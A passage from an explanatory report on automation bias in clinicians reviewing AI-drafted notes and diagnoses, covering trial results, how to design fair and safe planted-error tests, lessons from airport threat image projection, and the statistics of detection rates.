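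The doctors' own rate of 49% is also hard to interpret. They saw only errors that a professional had already missed, which were probably harder to find than the rest, so they might have caught a larger share in the software's raw output. But they were also reading back their own words, an advantage that few reviewers of AI suggestions have. Half of them signed more than 23 hours after the note came back, and by then may have forgotten some of what they had said.

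The doctors appear to have focused on clinically significant errors. These fell by 49% between the transcriptionist's version and the signed one, while other errors fell by 27%, from 420 to 307. Both figures are net changes, so the doctors may also have introduced a few new errors. Some dangerous errors still remained in the signed notes. In one case, the doctor had dictated oxycodone, an opioid painkiller, every four hours as needed. The software dropped "as needed", and neither the transcriptionist nor the doctor restored it, so the signed note called for a dose every four hours whether or not the patient was in pain.

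### Wrong diagnoses

A doctor can check a discharge note against what she remembers doing, but to check a suggested diagnosis she has to work out the right answer herself, often from the same facts that led the software to a wrong one.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomized trial that Qazi and colleagues ran with 44 physicians in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All had completed a 20-hour course on using language models that covered how to evaluate their output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o alongside the usual medical references. Half the physicians received the recommendations unchanged. For the other half, the researchers had inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

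Three physicians graded the answers without knowing which group each participant was in. They scored the list of possible diagnoses, the evidence given for and against them, and the proposed next steps. The group that received unchanged advice averaged 84.9%, and the group whose advice contained errors averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases in the first group and 76.1% in the second.

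These averages probably understate the effect of a wrong recommendation. If they cover all six cases, half of the second group's cases came with sound advice. If physicians in that group did as well as the others on those cases, their 76.1% average means they were right in only about 62% of the cases with planted errors, and the gap between the groups was 29 points instead of 14. The pathologists' automation bias rate of 7% was diluted in the same way. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* also reports that only about 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on those who saw the wrong advice was probably larger still.

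The trial didn't measure D or F. On its grading scale, a physician who rejects the AI's wrong diagnosis still loses points if she proposes the wrong test, and one who adopts it keeps some points if she gives sensible evidence on both sides.

The trial also can't show whether the training helped. *Can Physicians Still Verify AI?* (Ashoo, 2026) says the training made no difference to automation bias, but every participant had taken the course. Untrained physicians might have done just as badly or much worse. The trial does show that a 20-hour course and an average of twelve and a half minutes per case did not make physicians immune to automation bias.

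### Wrong information or automation bias

In a reply to the trial, Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu argued that its result may be the ordinary effect of wrong information and not automation bias. Misleading information leads people to make worse decisions whoever supplies it, so the physicians' scores might have fallen just as far if a senior colleague had suggested the same wrong diagnoses.

The trial can't resolve this objection because both groups received advice from ChatGPT. A group that received the same wrong suggestions from a person, such as in a colleague's note in the patient's file, would separate the two explanations. A group with no advice would also provide an unaided benchmark.

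Suppose physicians diagnose 80% of cases correctly without advice and 62% with wrong AI advice, a drop of 18 percentage points. If a colleague's wrong note lowers the figure to 64%, then 16 of the 18 points are the effect of wrong information from any source, and only two are due to the advice coming from a machine. If the colleague's note lowers it only to 77%, then 15 of the 18 points are due to the advice coming from a machine.

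The colleague's note would have to match the AI's recommendation in wording, length and apparent confidence. Otherwise the comparison would partly measure how persuasive the two texts were. But people may believe a language model partly because its text is fluent and well organised, and giving the colleague's note the same polish would remove that influence from the comparison.

A hospital that only wants to know how many errors get through has little need to distinguish physicians who trust AI too much from those who would believe advice from any source. A patient with a missed blood clot is in the same danger either way. The distinction matters more for choosing a remedy, such as the behavioral nudge that *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* tested with 72 AI-trained physicians. A warning about the limits of AI might help physicians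 who trust it too much. It would do less for those who accept the first plausible diagnosis they read, since they might need to form their own opinion before reading any advice.

Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*, randomly assigned 111 medical students to misleading AI explanations, correct ones or no AI. Compared with no AI, misleading explanations made the students' diagnoses significantly less accurate, while correct ones brought no significant improvement. Among these novices, at least, the difference in accuracy between the two AI groups reflects harm from wrong advice more than benefit from right advice. This may not hold for qualified physicians, who may know enough to use a good explanation. The objection by Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu applies here too, because all the explanations came from an AI.

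Other experiments with deliberately wrong advice have had similar results. Hudes's *Who pays physicians to catch AI medical errors?* describes a 2026 preprint, not yet peer-reviewed, in which 225 physicians made harmful decisions in written neurocritical-care cases far more often when the AI advice was wrong.

### Experience

The physician in Seoul who left the invented splint in the note was the least experienced of the six, but that could easily be chance. The mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues gives better evidence that experience helps, although wrong suggestions misled even very experienced radiologists. *Augmentation or erosion?* recounts that 27 radiologists assigned mammograms to standard categories after seeing a suggestion that supposedly came from a new AI product. The suggestions were all correct for the first ten images, to build the radiologists' trust, and wrong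 for 12 of the next 40.

| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the suggestion was right, the three groups were almost equally accurate. When it was wrong, the most experienced radiologists were more than twice as likely as the least experienced to give the correct rating. A department that tested its radiologists only on correct suggestions would miss this difference. The most experienced radiologists may simply have been better at reading mammograms, but confirming that would require testing the radiologists without AI suggestions.

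Junior clinicians detected an even smaller share of errors in a study that Ashoo describes. In simulated encounters, they noticed 15.8% of the hallucinations (false statements that a language model presents as fact) in medical information from GPT-4o, and 13% of the clinicians noticed none. They didn't catch more when the stakes were higher. The doctors who signed dictated notes, by contrast, removed a larger share of the clinically significant errors than of the trivial ones. This may be because a doctor who dictated a note knows which details her patient's treatment depends on, while a junior clinician reading about a simulated patient may not recognise which false statements are more dangerous.

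### Learning from patients' outcomes

Clinicians who miss an error might still discover it later, when patients don't respond as the AI predicted. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested this in two experiments with 223 physicians in total.

In the first experiment, 105 physicians recruited through an online survey platform each saw 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease, one after another. The physicians had worked for 13 years on average. An AI had supposedly classified 30 of the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and 30 as only slightly sensitive. For each patient, the physician decided whether to give the drug and immediately learned whether the patient had recovered. The classification was worthless, because in both groups 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it.

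The physicians gave the drug to 89.3% of the patients labeled highly sensitive and to 55.7% of the others. At the end they rated the drug's effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100. The correct rating was 50 for both groups, because the drug raised the chance of recovery by 50 percentage points in each. The average ratings were 69.5 for the highly sensitive group and 51 for the other, so the physicians still believed in the classification after seeing 60 outcomes that contradicted it.

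The physicians' own decisions help explain why. A physician who followed the average pattern treated about 27 of the 30 patients labeled highly sensitive and 17 of the 30 labeled slightly sensitive. At the experiment's recovery rates, about 19 patients would recover in the first group and 14 in the second. The first group would do better only because she had given the drug to more of its members, but if she compared the two totals, the difference would appear to confirm the AI's labels. To see the real cause, she had to compare treated patients with treated patients and untreated with untreated, and the first group had only about three untreated patients.

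If the physicians had treated both groups at the higher rate, each would have seen about five more recoveries. In the second experiment the drug had no effect, and the physicians did not notice.

It was reasonable for physicians to believe the labels at first. They saw no symptoms, history or test results, so the label was their only clue and they could not have detected a wrong one by reading carefully. The results therefore can't be used to estimate D or F, and there was no unaided group. The experiment tests a different safeguard, whether clinicians notice from patients' outcomes that a tool is unreliable. This should be harder in practice, because in the experiment each outcome appeared immediately and 60 patients had the same disease.

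After the last patient, the physicians rated the AI's reliability at 3.65 out of 5 on average. Neither this rating nor their general attitude toward AI significantly predicted how differently they treated the two groups, so surveys of trust would not have identified the physicians the labels influenced most.

The experiments also bear on whether wrong advice does more damage when it comes from a machine. Vinas and colleagues had earlier found the same pattern in a similar procedure with anonymous internet users, without attributing the classification to an AI. This gives some support to Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu's view that people can follow wrong information without any special faith in machines. The comparison is loose because the participants also differed. Only an experiment that gave different people the same physicians' labels, attributed to different sources, could settle the question.

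### Comparing the studies

None of these studies measured the agreement rate, the detected-error rate, the false-alarm rate and the unaided benchmark together.

| Study | Source of the errors | How common they were | What the researchers scored | What this measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biro and colleagues | Planted | 4 of 18 drafts | Whether the error was in the sent reply | D |
| Pediatric trial described by Yesil | The model's own | 44 counted in 58 drafts | Whether the error was in the final record | Detection of natural errors |
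| Song and colleagues | The model's own | 1 invention and 6 omissions in 50 drafts | Whether the invention was in the edited note | Detection of one natural error, and a benchmark for omissions |
| Zhou and colleagues | Speech software, after correction | 32 of 217 notes | Differences from the dictation | Detection of natural errors |
| Dratsch and colleagues | Planted | 12 of 40 images | Whether the rating was correct | Accuracy with right and wrong advice |
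| Qazi and colleagues | Planted | 3 of 6 cases | Quality of the diagnostic reasoning | Loss of accuracy compared with right advice |
| Vinas and colleagues | Built into the labels | All 60 patients | Treatment choices and judgments of the drug | Learning from outcomes |

The share of edited drafts in the pediatric trial comes closest to an agreement rate, but an edit may change only the style. So none of the studies has tested the rubber-stamp argument, which depends on near-total agreement in ordinary work and near-zero detection among the same clinicians. The low detection rates show that clinicians can miss most of the errors in a test, but not that those in a particular department approve everything they see.

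Across the four studies that followed individual errors in documents, physicians caught 76 of 171, or 44%, but this figure depends mostly on which errors the studies happened to include. They caught about 27 of 80 in Biro's experiment, 24 of 44 in the pediatric trial, 5 of 6 in Seoul and 20 of 41 in the dictated notes. The clinicians in the pediatric trial removed 82% of unsupported statements and corrected 27% of wrong expansions, which comes to 55% because there were 22 of each. If the model had made 40 unsupported statements and 4 wrong expansions, the same clinicians, checking just as carefully, would have caught about 77% of the errors, compared with about 32% if those numbers were reversed.

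The physicians in Qazi's trial also had more time, with more than twelve minutes for each case, while those in Seoul spent about half a minute on each note. But the tasks differed too, so this comparison doesn't show that less time leads to better checking. Deleting a mention of a splint that nobody applied takes a few seconds, while recognising a plausible but wrong diagnosis may take longer than twelve minutes. Measuring the effect of time pressure would require a study that varies the time allowed for the same task.

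The share of cases with errors also varied, and a high share can make reviewers unusually suspicious. What counts as unrealistically high depends on the kind of document. According to *For the record*, studies of AI-drafted notes have reported hallucinations in 1.47% of sentences, and 44% of those hallucinations could change a patient's diagnosis or treatment if uncorrected. If such errors occur independently, a 20-sentence note has about a one-in-eight chance of containing a serious one. Four faulty drafts in 18 is less than twice that rate, but three faulty recommendations in six is about four times that rate.

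Scoring rules can change the result even when clinicians behave identically. Comparing drafts with sent messages, as in Biro's experiment, counts an error as caught even if the clinician removed it by luck. A physician who lists the right diagnosis second, after the AI's wrong one, would get partial credit from Qazi's graders but none if only correct first choices counted.

The studies also differ in what was at stake. Only the pediatric trial and the dictated notes involved reviews that became part of real patients' records. *Do as AI say*, an earlier experiment on imaging advice, acknowledges that a web-based test can't fully capture the risk in a real decision. It used only eight cases so that enough physicians would be willing to finish. Participants may check less carefully than usual if they know that no patient will suffer, or more carefully if they know that researchers are watching,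 and it is hard to tell which effect is larger.

Comparisons within a study avoid most of these problems. In the pediatric trial, the same clinicians reviewed the same drafts under the same conditions and removed unsupported statements three times as often as they corrected wrong abbreviations. Differences in staff, time pressure or the total number of errors can't explain that gap, although the two kinds of error may not have mattered equally to the children's care.

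## Building a fair and safe test

A hospital has to measure the detected-error rate with its own clinicians and its own tool, because the rates in these studies depend heavily on which errors the researchers chose and how clinicians came across them. The test is fair if a careful clinician could find the planted errors under her usual working conditions, and safe if those errors can't reach patients.

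### Writing the errors

The best errors to plant are copies of mistakes the tool already makes. If auditors have rechecked a few hundred of its suggestions, the test can include the same kinds of mistake in similar proportions. A hospital without its own audit can start from published ones. *Should I and Can I Use AI for Forensic Psychiatry Report Writing?* (2026) cites a study by Grolleau and colleagues of 100 AI-written clinical summaries, of which 2 contained hallucinations and 25 left something out. A test containing only false statements would not cover omissions, the most common problem in those summaries.

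Test writers can also use published lists of error types to find mistakes they might not think of themselves. The list in *Artificial Intelligence–Mediated Discharge Document for Accessible Health Care (AIM-HEALTH)*, a study protocol from July 2026, includes contradictions between sections and oversimplifications that make instructions vague. For example, "Take your usual dose" is too vague if the dose has just changed.

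The writer plants an omission by removing one important fact from an otherwise accurate draft. The fact should be one that clinicians normally include. The items omitted from the Seoul drafts would not qualify, because Song and colleagues found that most handwritten notes lacked them too.

Each error also needs a severity grade. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, physicians trying out a note-writing tool rated errors from 0 to 5 by the harm each could do if left uncorrected. Difficulty needs a separate grade, because a tenfold overdose and a missing allergy may be equally dangerous but are not equally easy to spot.

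Experts can misjudge difficulty. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the ordinary work of 14 radiologists, and later had six of them read all 100 in a laboratory. The radiologists missed 15 of the cancers in ordinary work, and all six laboratory readers found seven of those 15. The radiologist who chose the cases had rated six of these seven at 4 or 5 for difficulty, and three of the other eight. The numbers are small, but her ratings were, if anything, higher for the cancers that were easier in the laboratory. Trying the items on a few clinicians who won't take the test is safer than relying on an expert's ratings.

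Before using an item, the hospital should ask two or three clinicians who didn't write it to confirm that the error is real and can be found from the record. They should first review the draft without knowing whether it contains an error, because a mistake looks obvious to someone who already knows where it is. Evans and colleagues report that when experts review the earlier mammograms of women later found to have cancer, the share of cancers they consider missed ranges from 10% to 35%, depending partly on whether they know about the diagnosis. The writer then shows the clinicians the error and asks whether they agree that it is an error. If they disagree, or if none of them found it unprompted, the item isn't a fair test.

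Each draft should also have a clean version, identical except for the error. If half the clinicians see one version and half see the other, differences in length, tone or the patient's condition can't explain why they treat the versions differently. The confirming clinicians should check the clean version too.

### One item, from record to score

Suppose auditors have found that the drafting tool sometimes copies doses from old clinic letters. The apixaban message could then become a test item like this:

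| Part of the item | Content |
|---|---|
| Source record | A medication list with apixaban 2.5 mg twice a day, last week's cardiology note explaining the change, and an older letter giving 5 mg |
| Patient's message | A question about how much apixaban she should be taking |
| Draft with the seeded error | A clear and otherwise correct reply that gives 5 mg twice a day |
| Clean version | The same reply with 2.5 mg twice a day |
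| Severity | 4 out of 5, because the higher dose could cause a serious bleed |
| Difficulty | Moderate, because 5 mg is a standard dose and looks normal |
| Caught | The physician identifies the wrong dose and corrects it, or stops the reply because of it |
| Missed | The reply still gives 5 mg, or the dose has gone but the physician can't say why |
| False alarm (clean version) | The physician changes the correct dose, or stops the reply because she thinks the dose is wrong |

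The confirming clinicians might point out that the pharmacy's list still shows 5 mg. A physician who trusted that list would have a reasonable excuse for approving the draft, so the writer should correct the list or drop the item.

Scoring requires both a text comparison and a human reader. Guo and colleagues found that clinicians often reorganise AI drafts, for example by moving passages to other sections or merging repeated ones. Software that compares the draft with the final message line by line might record a dose as deleted when the physician has only moved it. The scorer should read the final message and judge what dose it would lead the patient to take.

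### Where to run the test

The hospital can show clinicians these items in an announced simulation, in a copy of the working system loaded with past cases, or in live work with software that intercepts the planted error.

| Setting | Realism | Risk to patients | Staff time | Effect on the record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Announced simulation | Low, since clinicians know it is a test | None | Every review is extra work | None |
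| Copy of the system | Moderate: familiar screens and real messages, but no real consequences | None to their care, some to their privacy | Extra reviews, plus the work of building the copy | None on the live record |
| Live work | High | Small if interception works, possibly serious if it fails | Few extra minutes per clinician, but a lot of preparation and monitoring | Someone has to remove all traces of the test |

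A simulation gives the hospital the most control. The hospital can include as many errors and clean cases as it needs, and have some clinicians work without AI as a benchmark. But simulations take a lot of clinicians' time. The six radiologists in Evans's laboratory session each spent about three hours on the 100 cases.

Clinicians in a simulation may also look harder for errors than they usually do. *Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow* describes an experiment by Gertz and colleagues with 200 radiology reports containing planted omissions, insertions, spelling mistakes and left-right confusions. Senior radiologists caught 89.3% of the errors, and a group of attending radiologists and residents caught 80.0%. These high rates show how many errors people can catch when that is their task. If a hospital's physicians caught 85% of errors in a simulation but 30% in live work,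 the hospital could conclude that most of them know enough to catch the errors, and could look for the cause of the lower rate in their working conditions.

*A Secure User Interface for Preclinical Evaluation of AI* (Gleason, Kidu and colleagues, 2026) describes a copy of the working system that the team built at Johns Hopkins to try out AI tools on patient messages. A hospital could adapt this copy for its own test. It holds 6,941 real messages from 497 patients and has no connection to the live record. Software masks names, dates and other identifying details, but a manual check found 4 identifiers it had missed, so the team treats even the masked messages as confidential.

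The system would need changes before it could test clinicians. The masking sometimes removes drug names, which would make a wrong dose impossible to find. Clinicians and others who tried the system also asked for more information about each patient. Clinicians would need that information to check a suggestion, so the copy would have to include the medication list, the letters and the notes. Even then, the test could not reproduce the conditions of working through a full inbox at the end of a long day.

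Live testing comes closest to ordinary work. Evans and colleagues spread their 100 mammograms over nine months, so each radiologist read only about eight, and none reported recognising one as a test case. The researchers had to invent names and identification numbers, attach suitable histories and keep the cases out of the official results. A hospital is better off starting with a simulation or a copy, and moving to live work only once it has reliable items and has tested the interception.

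### Safeguards for live tests

A hospital should get approval before it starts the test. The hospital's ethics board approved the mammogram study, and all 14 radiologists gave written consent. A test classed as quality improvement may not need the same review, but someone outside the project should still approve the planted errors, the types of message the test will exclude, and the rules on who sees the results.

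The hospital should then tell staff that tests will take place, but not when. Airport screeners, for example, know that their employer monitors them with planted threats. In *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016), the experimenters told participants about the added test images because they believed it would be impossible to deceive professional radiologists in a clinic. The notice should also tell clinicians to treat every error as real. Otherwise, a physician who finds one of the tool's own dosing errors might assume it is a test and let it through.

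Interception has to be automatic. With an invented patient, as in the mammogram study, the software only has to keep the case out of official reports. An invented patient could work in a shared inbox where physicians answer strangers' messages, but a doctor would probably notice an unknown name among her own patients. If the error is in a draft for a real patient, the software must hold the message when the physician presses send. Even if the test software crashes, the message should not be able to go out.

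Holding the message doesn't stop the physician from acting on it in other ways. She might phone the patient, tell a nurse the wrong dose or write a new prescription while the draft is open. The hospital should block related orders until the test ends and avoid planting errors likely to prompt immediate action. It should also leave urgent messages out of the test, because a delay of a few minutes could matter to someone with signs of a blood clot.

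As soon as the physician has made her decision, the software should ask what she noticed and then reveal the error, whether or not she caught it. Evans and colleagues told radiologists about a test case only if they tried to file an abnormal report, so those who missed a cancer were not told at the time. This was acceptable because the patients were fictitious. A physician who has just approved 5 mg for a real patient needs to know about the error before she speaks to that patient. She then reviews the original draft from the beginning, and the screen should warn her that it may also contain errors.

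Next, the hospital has to remove the planted text from the patient's record and from anything that draws on it, such as later AI drafts, billing data and the tool's training data. It should keep a separate, restricted log of what the physician saw and did, in case anyone needs to reconstruct the events.

The last safeguard is a stopping rule, written before the test begins. The test should end at once if a planted error reaches a patient or remains in the record, and pause if replies to patients become noticeably slower. Someone who isn't responsible for the results should have the authority to stop the test.

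### Fictional bombs in real luggage

The closest working precedent is threat image projection (TIP), which airports have used for more than twenty years. A TIP system adds a prerecorded X-ray image of a bomb, gun, knife or other prohibited item to the image of a real passenger's bag, typically for 1% to 4% of bags. If the screener sees something suspicious, she presses a button, and a message immediately shows whether the system had added a threat. If it had, she examines the bag again without the added image. Otherwise, staff search the bag. If she doesn't respond to a projected image in time, a message shows that she missed it (Hofer and Schwaninger, 2005, *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance*).

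Airports measure a screener's performance by the share of fictional threats she finds. The European Union requires extra training for screeners who score below a threshold, and some airports also reward or penalise screeners based on their scores. Yet until recently there was little evidence that the scores were consistent or reflected how well screeners find real threats.

In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025) examined 1,199,838 fictional threats shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. They repeatedly split each screener's results into two random halves and checked whether screeners who did well on one half also did well on the other. From this they calculated the scores' reliability, which is the share of the variation that comes from real differences between screeners rather than chance (70% for a reliability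 of 0.7).

About 100 fictional threats per screener were enough for a reliability of 0.7, as long as screeners found fewer than 90% of them on average. By the last six months of the study, the average detection rate had risen, and the same reliability required 189 threats per screener because most scores were close to the maximum and differed less between screeners. The screeners may have become more skilled or got used to the images. Each library contained about 1,000 images, which showed some 250 objects from four angles, and the airport replaced at least 10% of the images each year.

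To find out whether TIP scores reflected real detection, Buser and colleagues compared them with the results of 1,184 covert tests, in which people recruited by the airport tried to get real prohibited items through security in their luggage. Each standard deviation increase in a screener's TIP score was associated with nearly 50% higher odds of finding the item, which would raise a detection rate of 79% to about 85%.

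But the average detection rate in the covert tests was also 79%, lower than the average in TIP. The planted images were therefore useful for ranking screeners but overstated how many real threats screeners would find. If a hospital's planted errors are also easier to catch than natural ones, it could still use them to compare departments or follow changes over time, but it shouldn't take a D of 70% to mean that clinicians catch 70% of the tool's own errors.

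Buser (2023) points out in *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* that most TIP data also lack a false-alarm rate, so a high score may partly reflect a low threshold for rejecting bags. The airport's system counted how many ordinary bags screeners rejected, but that count overstated false alarms because many of the bags contained forbidden liquids or other items that screeners were right to stop.

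### How clinics differ from airports

The screeners in the study searched each image themselves because their X-ray machines had no automated explosive detection. TIP can therefore show whether someone is good at searching, but not whether she defers to a machine's suggestion. A physician reading a fluent draft, by contrast, sees an answer before she begins to check it.

TIP also works by adding an object to an image, so it doesn't show how to test for errors where information is left out. The X-ray usually gives the screener enough evidence to decide whether to stop the bag, but a physician may have to compare a draft with a medication list, two letters and what she remembers of the patient. If any of these sources conflicts with the answer the test treats as correct, the test is unfair.

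Screeners also review far more images than most physicians review AI drafts in the same period. They saw an average of 345 fictional threats in six months, which at the airport's rate of 2.9% means nearly 12,000 images per screener. A hospital that wanted to plant as many errors per physician would have to put them in a much larger share of drafts, which could change how physicians review the rest.

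Finally, a TIP image exists only on the screen, and staff can examine the bag again while the passenger waits. A wrong dose planted in a draft can spread to a phone call, a prescription or another doctor's notes. A hospital would therefore need a far more elaborate system than an airport does to intercept planted errors.

### Why rare errors are easier to miss

People miss a larger share of the things they are looking for when those things are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. At Evans and colleagues' hospital, about 0.3% of mammograms in ordinary screening showed cancer, and adding the test cases raised this to about 1%. In the laboratory, half the images showed cancer.

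| | Cancers missed | Healthy patients flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary work, about 1% with cancer | 30% | 20% |
| Laboratory, 50% with cancer | 12% | 27% |

The difference in false alarms was not statistically significant. If it was real, the radiologists probably had a lower threshold for reporting cancer in the laboratory. The rates give a c of about 0.16 in ordinary work and −0.28 in the laboratory. But d′ also rises from about 1.4 to 1.8, so threshold alone may not explain why they found more cancers. The laboratory also had no interruptions or real patients, and such differences could explain part of the result. Evans and colleagues doubt that motivation was the cause, since radiologists should care more about patients who appear to be real.

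The effect on the threshold is well established. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications and found that people became much more reluctant to report a target when targets were rare. Their ability to tell targets from non-targets did not change reliably. Smaller studies tended to report larger shifts, possibly because journals are more likely to publish striking results, so the true shift may be smaller than the average.

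Planting many errors can reverse the effect. Chen and Howe had volunteers search for targets in computer-generated images that stood in for mammograms. They added enough test images to raise the share containing a target from 4% to 44%. Volunteers found more of the original targets but also raised more false alarms, and there was no convincing evidence that they had become better at telling images with targets from images without them.

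*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reports a more hopeful result. In the first experiment, 102 students looked for a letter T among similar shapes. At first, 10% of displays contained a T. Adding 50 displays that all contained a T, and telling the students so after each one, raised the share to 25%. The students then found more of the T's in the original displays without raising more false alarms. Later experiments suggested that the improvement came from expecting more targets, and that it was greatest for targets resembling the added ones.

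If the same holds for AI drafts, a hospital that plants many wrong doses may make its physicians better at finding wrong doses but little better at finding missing allergies. This is an extrapolation, because these experiments involved searching images rather than checking text against a patient's record. The safest course is to plant errors of several types and keep them rare. If 3% of a tool's drafts are wrong, adding one faulty draft to every hundred raises the share only to about 4%. Adding 20 raises it to 19%, which could make D much higher than in ordinary work.

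Airports use TIP partly to increase vigilance. A hospital that planted errors permanently could also count the extra vigilance as a benefit, and its D would measure how well clinicians check while the programme is running. But the result of a test that stopped after a month would not be good evidence of how well clinicians check for the rest of the year.

### Errors that look planted

A test also overstates detection if clinicians can recognise the planted errors as artificial. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, asked 51 screeners to rate 600 X-ray images to which software had added a threat. They judged that 34% had visible flaws or showed an unrealistic scene. Some threats seemed to pass through the heel of a shoe or float at an odd angle, and in one example a gun lay in plain view on top of a small purse.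 The problem affected 65% of the images of loose items in a tray, but only 8% of those with a bag. A screener who learns to look for such flaws will get a good score without getting better at finding real weapons.

An AI draft can have similar flaws. A sentence written by a member of the test team may not sound like the tool, and an invented patient may have a suspiciously short history. It helps to word the error as the tool would and to base the case on a real record. The hospital can also mix planted errors with ones that auditors found in real drafts and ask a few clinicians to guess which are which. If they guess correctly much more than half the time, the planted ones need more work. Even good items become less useful as staff see and discuss them, so the hospital has to keep writing new ones.

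### Testing the system without punishing people

Some clinicians will see planted errors as a trap, especially if managers can see their individual scores. A physician who expects a penalty for missing an error has a reason to reject anything doubtful, which would raise both D and F. Colleagues might also warn one another when they find a planted error.

Individual scores are also a weak basis for discipline. Buser and colleagues recommend a reliability of at least 0.8, and ideally above 0.9, when results have consequences for a person. In the last six months of their study, reaching 0.9 would have taken 728 fictional threats per screener, more than any of them had seen. Few hospitals could plant even 50 errors per physician without filling her inbox with them.

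Measuring a whole department takes fewer cases from each person, and the results are often more useful. Evans and colleagues could not control which radiologist read which test case, so they treated all 14 as a single observer, and each had to read only about eight cases. If 15 of 20 physicians send the wrong apixaban dose and the message screen doesn't show the medication list, the hospital should ask why the list is missing before it blames any of them. If the list was on the screen, the misses might have another cause, such as a target for how many messages physicians answer in an hour.

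Before the test begins, the hospital should decide who will see individual results and say so in the notice to staff. One reasonable arrangement is for each physician to receive her own results privately, while managers see only the department's. If the results suggest that a physician approves every draft within two seconds, the hospital should review a sample of her real work before drawing conclusions about her, because a few planted errors can't show whether she usually checks.

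## How many planted errors are needed

A handful of planted errors gives only a very rough estimate of a physician's detected-error rate, D. According to PcMED Project, each of the 20 physicians in Biro's experiment reviewed four drafts with errors. They caught about a third of the errors on average. Even if every physician had the same one-in-three chance of catching each error, we would expect about four of the 20 to catch none, and the chance that at least one would catch all four would be about one in five. The physician who caught all four may therefore have been lucky, and a colleague who caught none may be as careful as the rest.

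### When clinicians catch nothing

A confidence interval gives the range of detection rates that fit a result reasonably well. If a physician catches none of n seeded errors, the interval starts at 0%. To find where it ends, suppose her true detection rate is p. She misses each error with probability 1 − p, so she misses all n with probability (1 − p)^n. A two-sided 95% interval leaves 2.5% at each end, so the upper limit is the value of p at which missing everything has a probability of 2.5%:

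(1 − p)^n = 0.025, so p = 1 − 0.025^(1/n)

For a clinician who catches none of the n planted errors, the upper limit for D is 1 minus the nth root of 0.025. With four errors, that root is about 0.40, so D could be as high as 60%. For a clinician who catches every error, the lower limit is the root itself.

| Seeded errors | If she catches none, D could be as high as | If she catches all, D could be as low as |
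|---|---|---|
| 4 | 60% | 40% |
| 10 | 31% | 69% |
| 20 | 17% | 83% |
| 60 | 6% | 94% |

So a claim of near-zero detection needs a fairly large test. A physician who misses all ten planted errors could still have a true D of 31%, which is close to the average in Biro's experiment.

Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend a shortcut to surgeons who have never had a disaster with a particular operation and might assume that its risk is zero. After n cases without a disaster, where n is more than 30, the highest plausible risk is about 3/n. With 60 cases this gives 5%. The figure would be 6% if the 5% chance of error were split between both ends of the interval, but the shortcut puts it all at the upper end.

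The other rates need intervals too. A department that raises no false alarms on 60 clean cases could still have a false-alarm rate, F, of 6%, which would mean rejecting nearly 600 good suggestions in every 10,000. Audits of the AI error rate, e, are often small. *Quality assessment of large language model–generated prior authorization letters in nephrology* examined 29 AI-written letters and found a false statement in one, or about 3.5%, with an exact interval of 0.1% to 18%. Six of the letters had wrong diagnostic codes, so e would be at least 21% for a hospital that counted those as errors.

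When clinicians catch some errors and miss others, statistical software can calculate the exact interval. Catching 10 of 40 gives a D of 25%, with an interval from 13% to 41%. Catching 50 of 200 also gives 25%, but the interval narrows to between 19% and 32%. Halving the width of an interval takes about four times as many planted errors.

### Answers from the same clinician

These calculations assume that the answers are independent. But a physician who doesn't open the medication list for one draft will probably not open it for the next, so her second miss is less informative than a colleague's miss. *Intra-cluster correlation coefficients in adults with diabetes in primary care practices* makes the same point about patients at the same practice. If those patients are all identical, measuring more than one of them has no advantage.

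If ten physicians each catch half the errors, every additional planted error adds as much information as the last. But if five catch every error and five catch none, planting more than one error per physician adds no information, so 200 planted errors across the group provide only as much information as ten.

The intraclass correlation, r, measures this resemblance. It is the share of the variation in answers that comes from differences between clinicians, and it is 0 if all the physicians are equally good and 1 if each of them catches either everything or nothing. *Intraclass Correlation and Variance in the Characteristics of Primary Care Patients* gives the standard formula for how much larger a sample has to be as a result:

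design effect = 1 + (m − 1)r

where m is the number of observations from each clinician. If 20 clinicians review 10 seeded errors each and r is 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9. The 200 observations then carry as much information as 200 / 1.9, or about 105, independent ones. If the clinicians catch 45% of the errors, the interval for D runs from about 35% to 55%. An analyst who treated all 200 answers as independent would report 38% to 52%.

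No study has established what r is for checking AI suggestions. *Clustering of continuous and binary outcomes at the general practice level* found a median of 0.01 in 17 primary care trials and cites an earlier review with values from 0 to 0.28. Those figures measure how similar patients' outcomes are within a practice, and one person's checking habits are probably more consistent. In the mammography experiment that *Augmentation or erosion?* recounts, when the AI's suggestion was wrong, radiologists still gave the right rating between 19.8% and 45.5% of the time, depending on their experience. If the three experience groups were equally large, that difference alone would make r about 0.06. The airport data of Buser and colleagues imply about 0.02. An r of 0.1 is therefore a cautious assumption for planning, and a hospital should replace it with an estimate from its own results.

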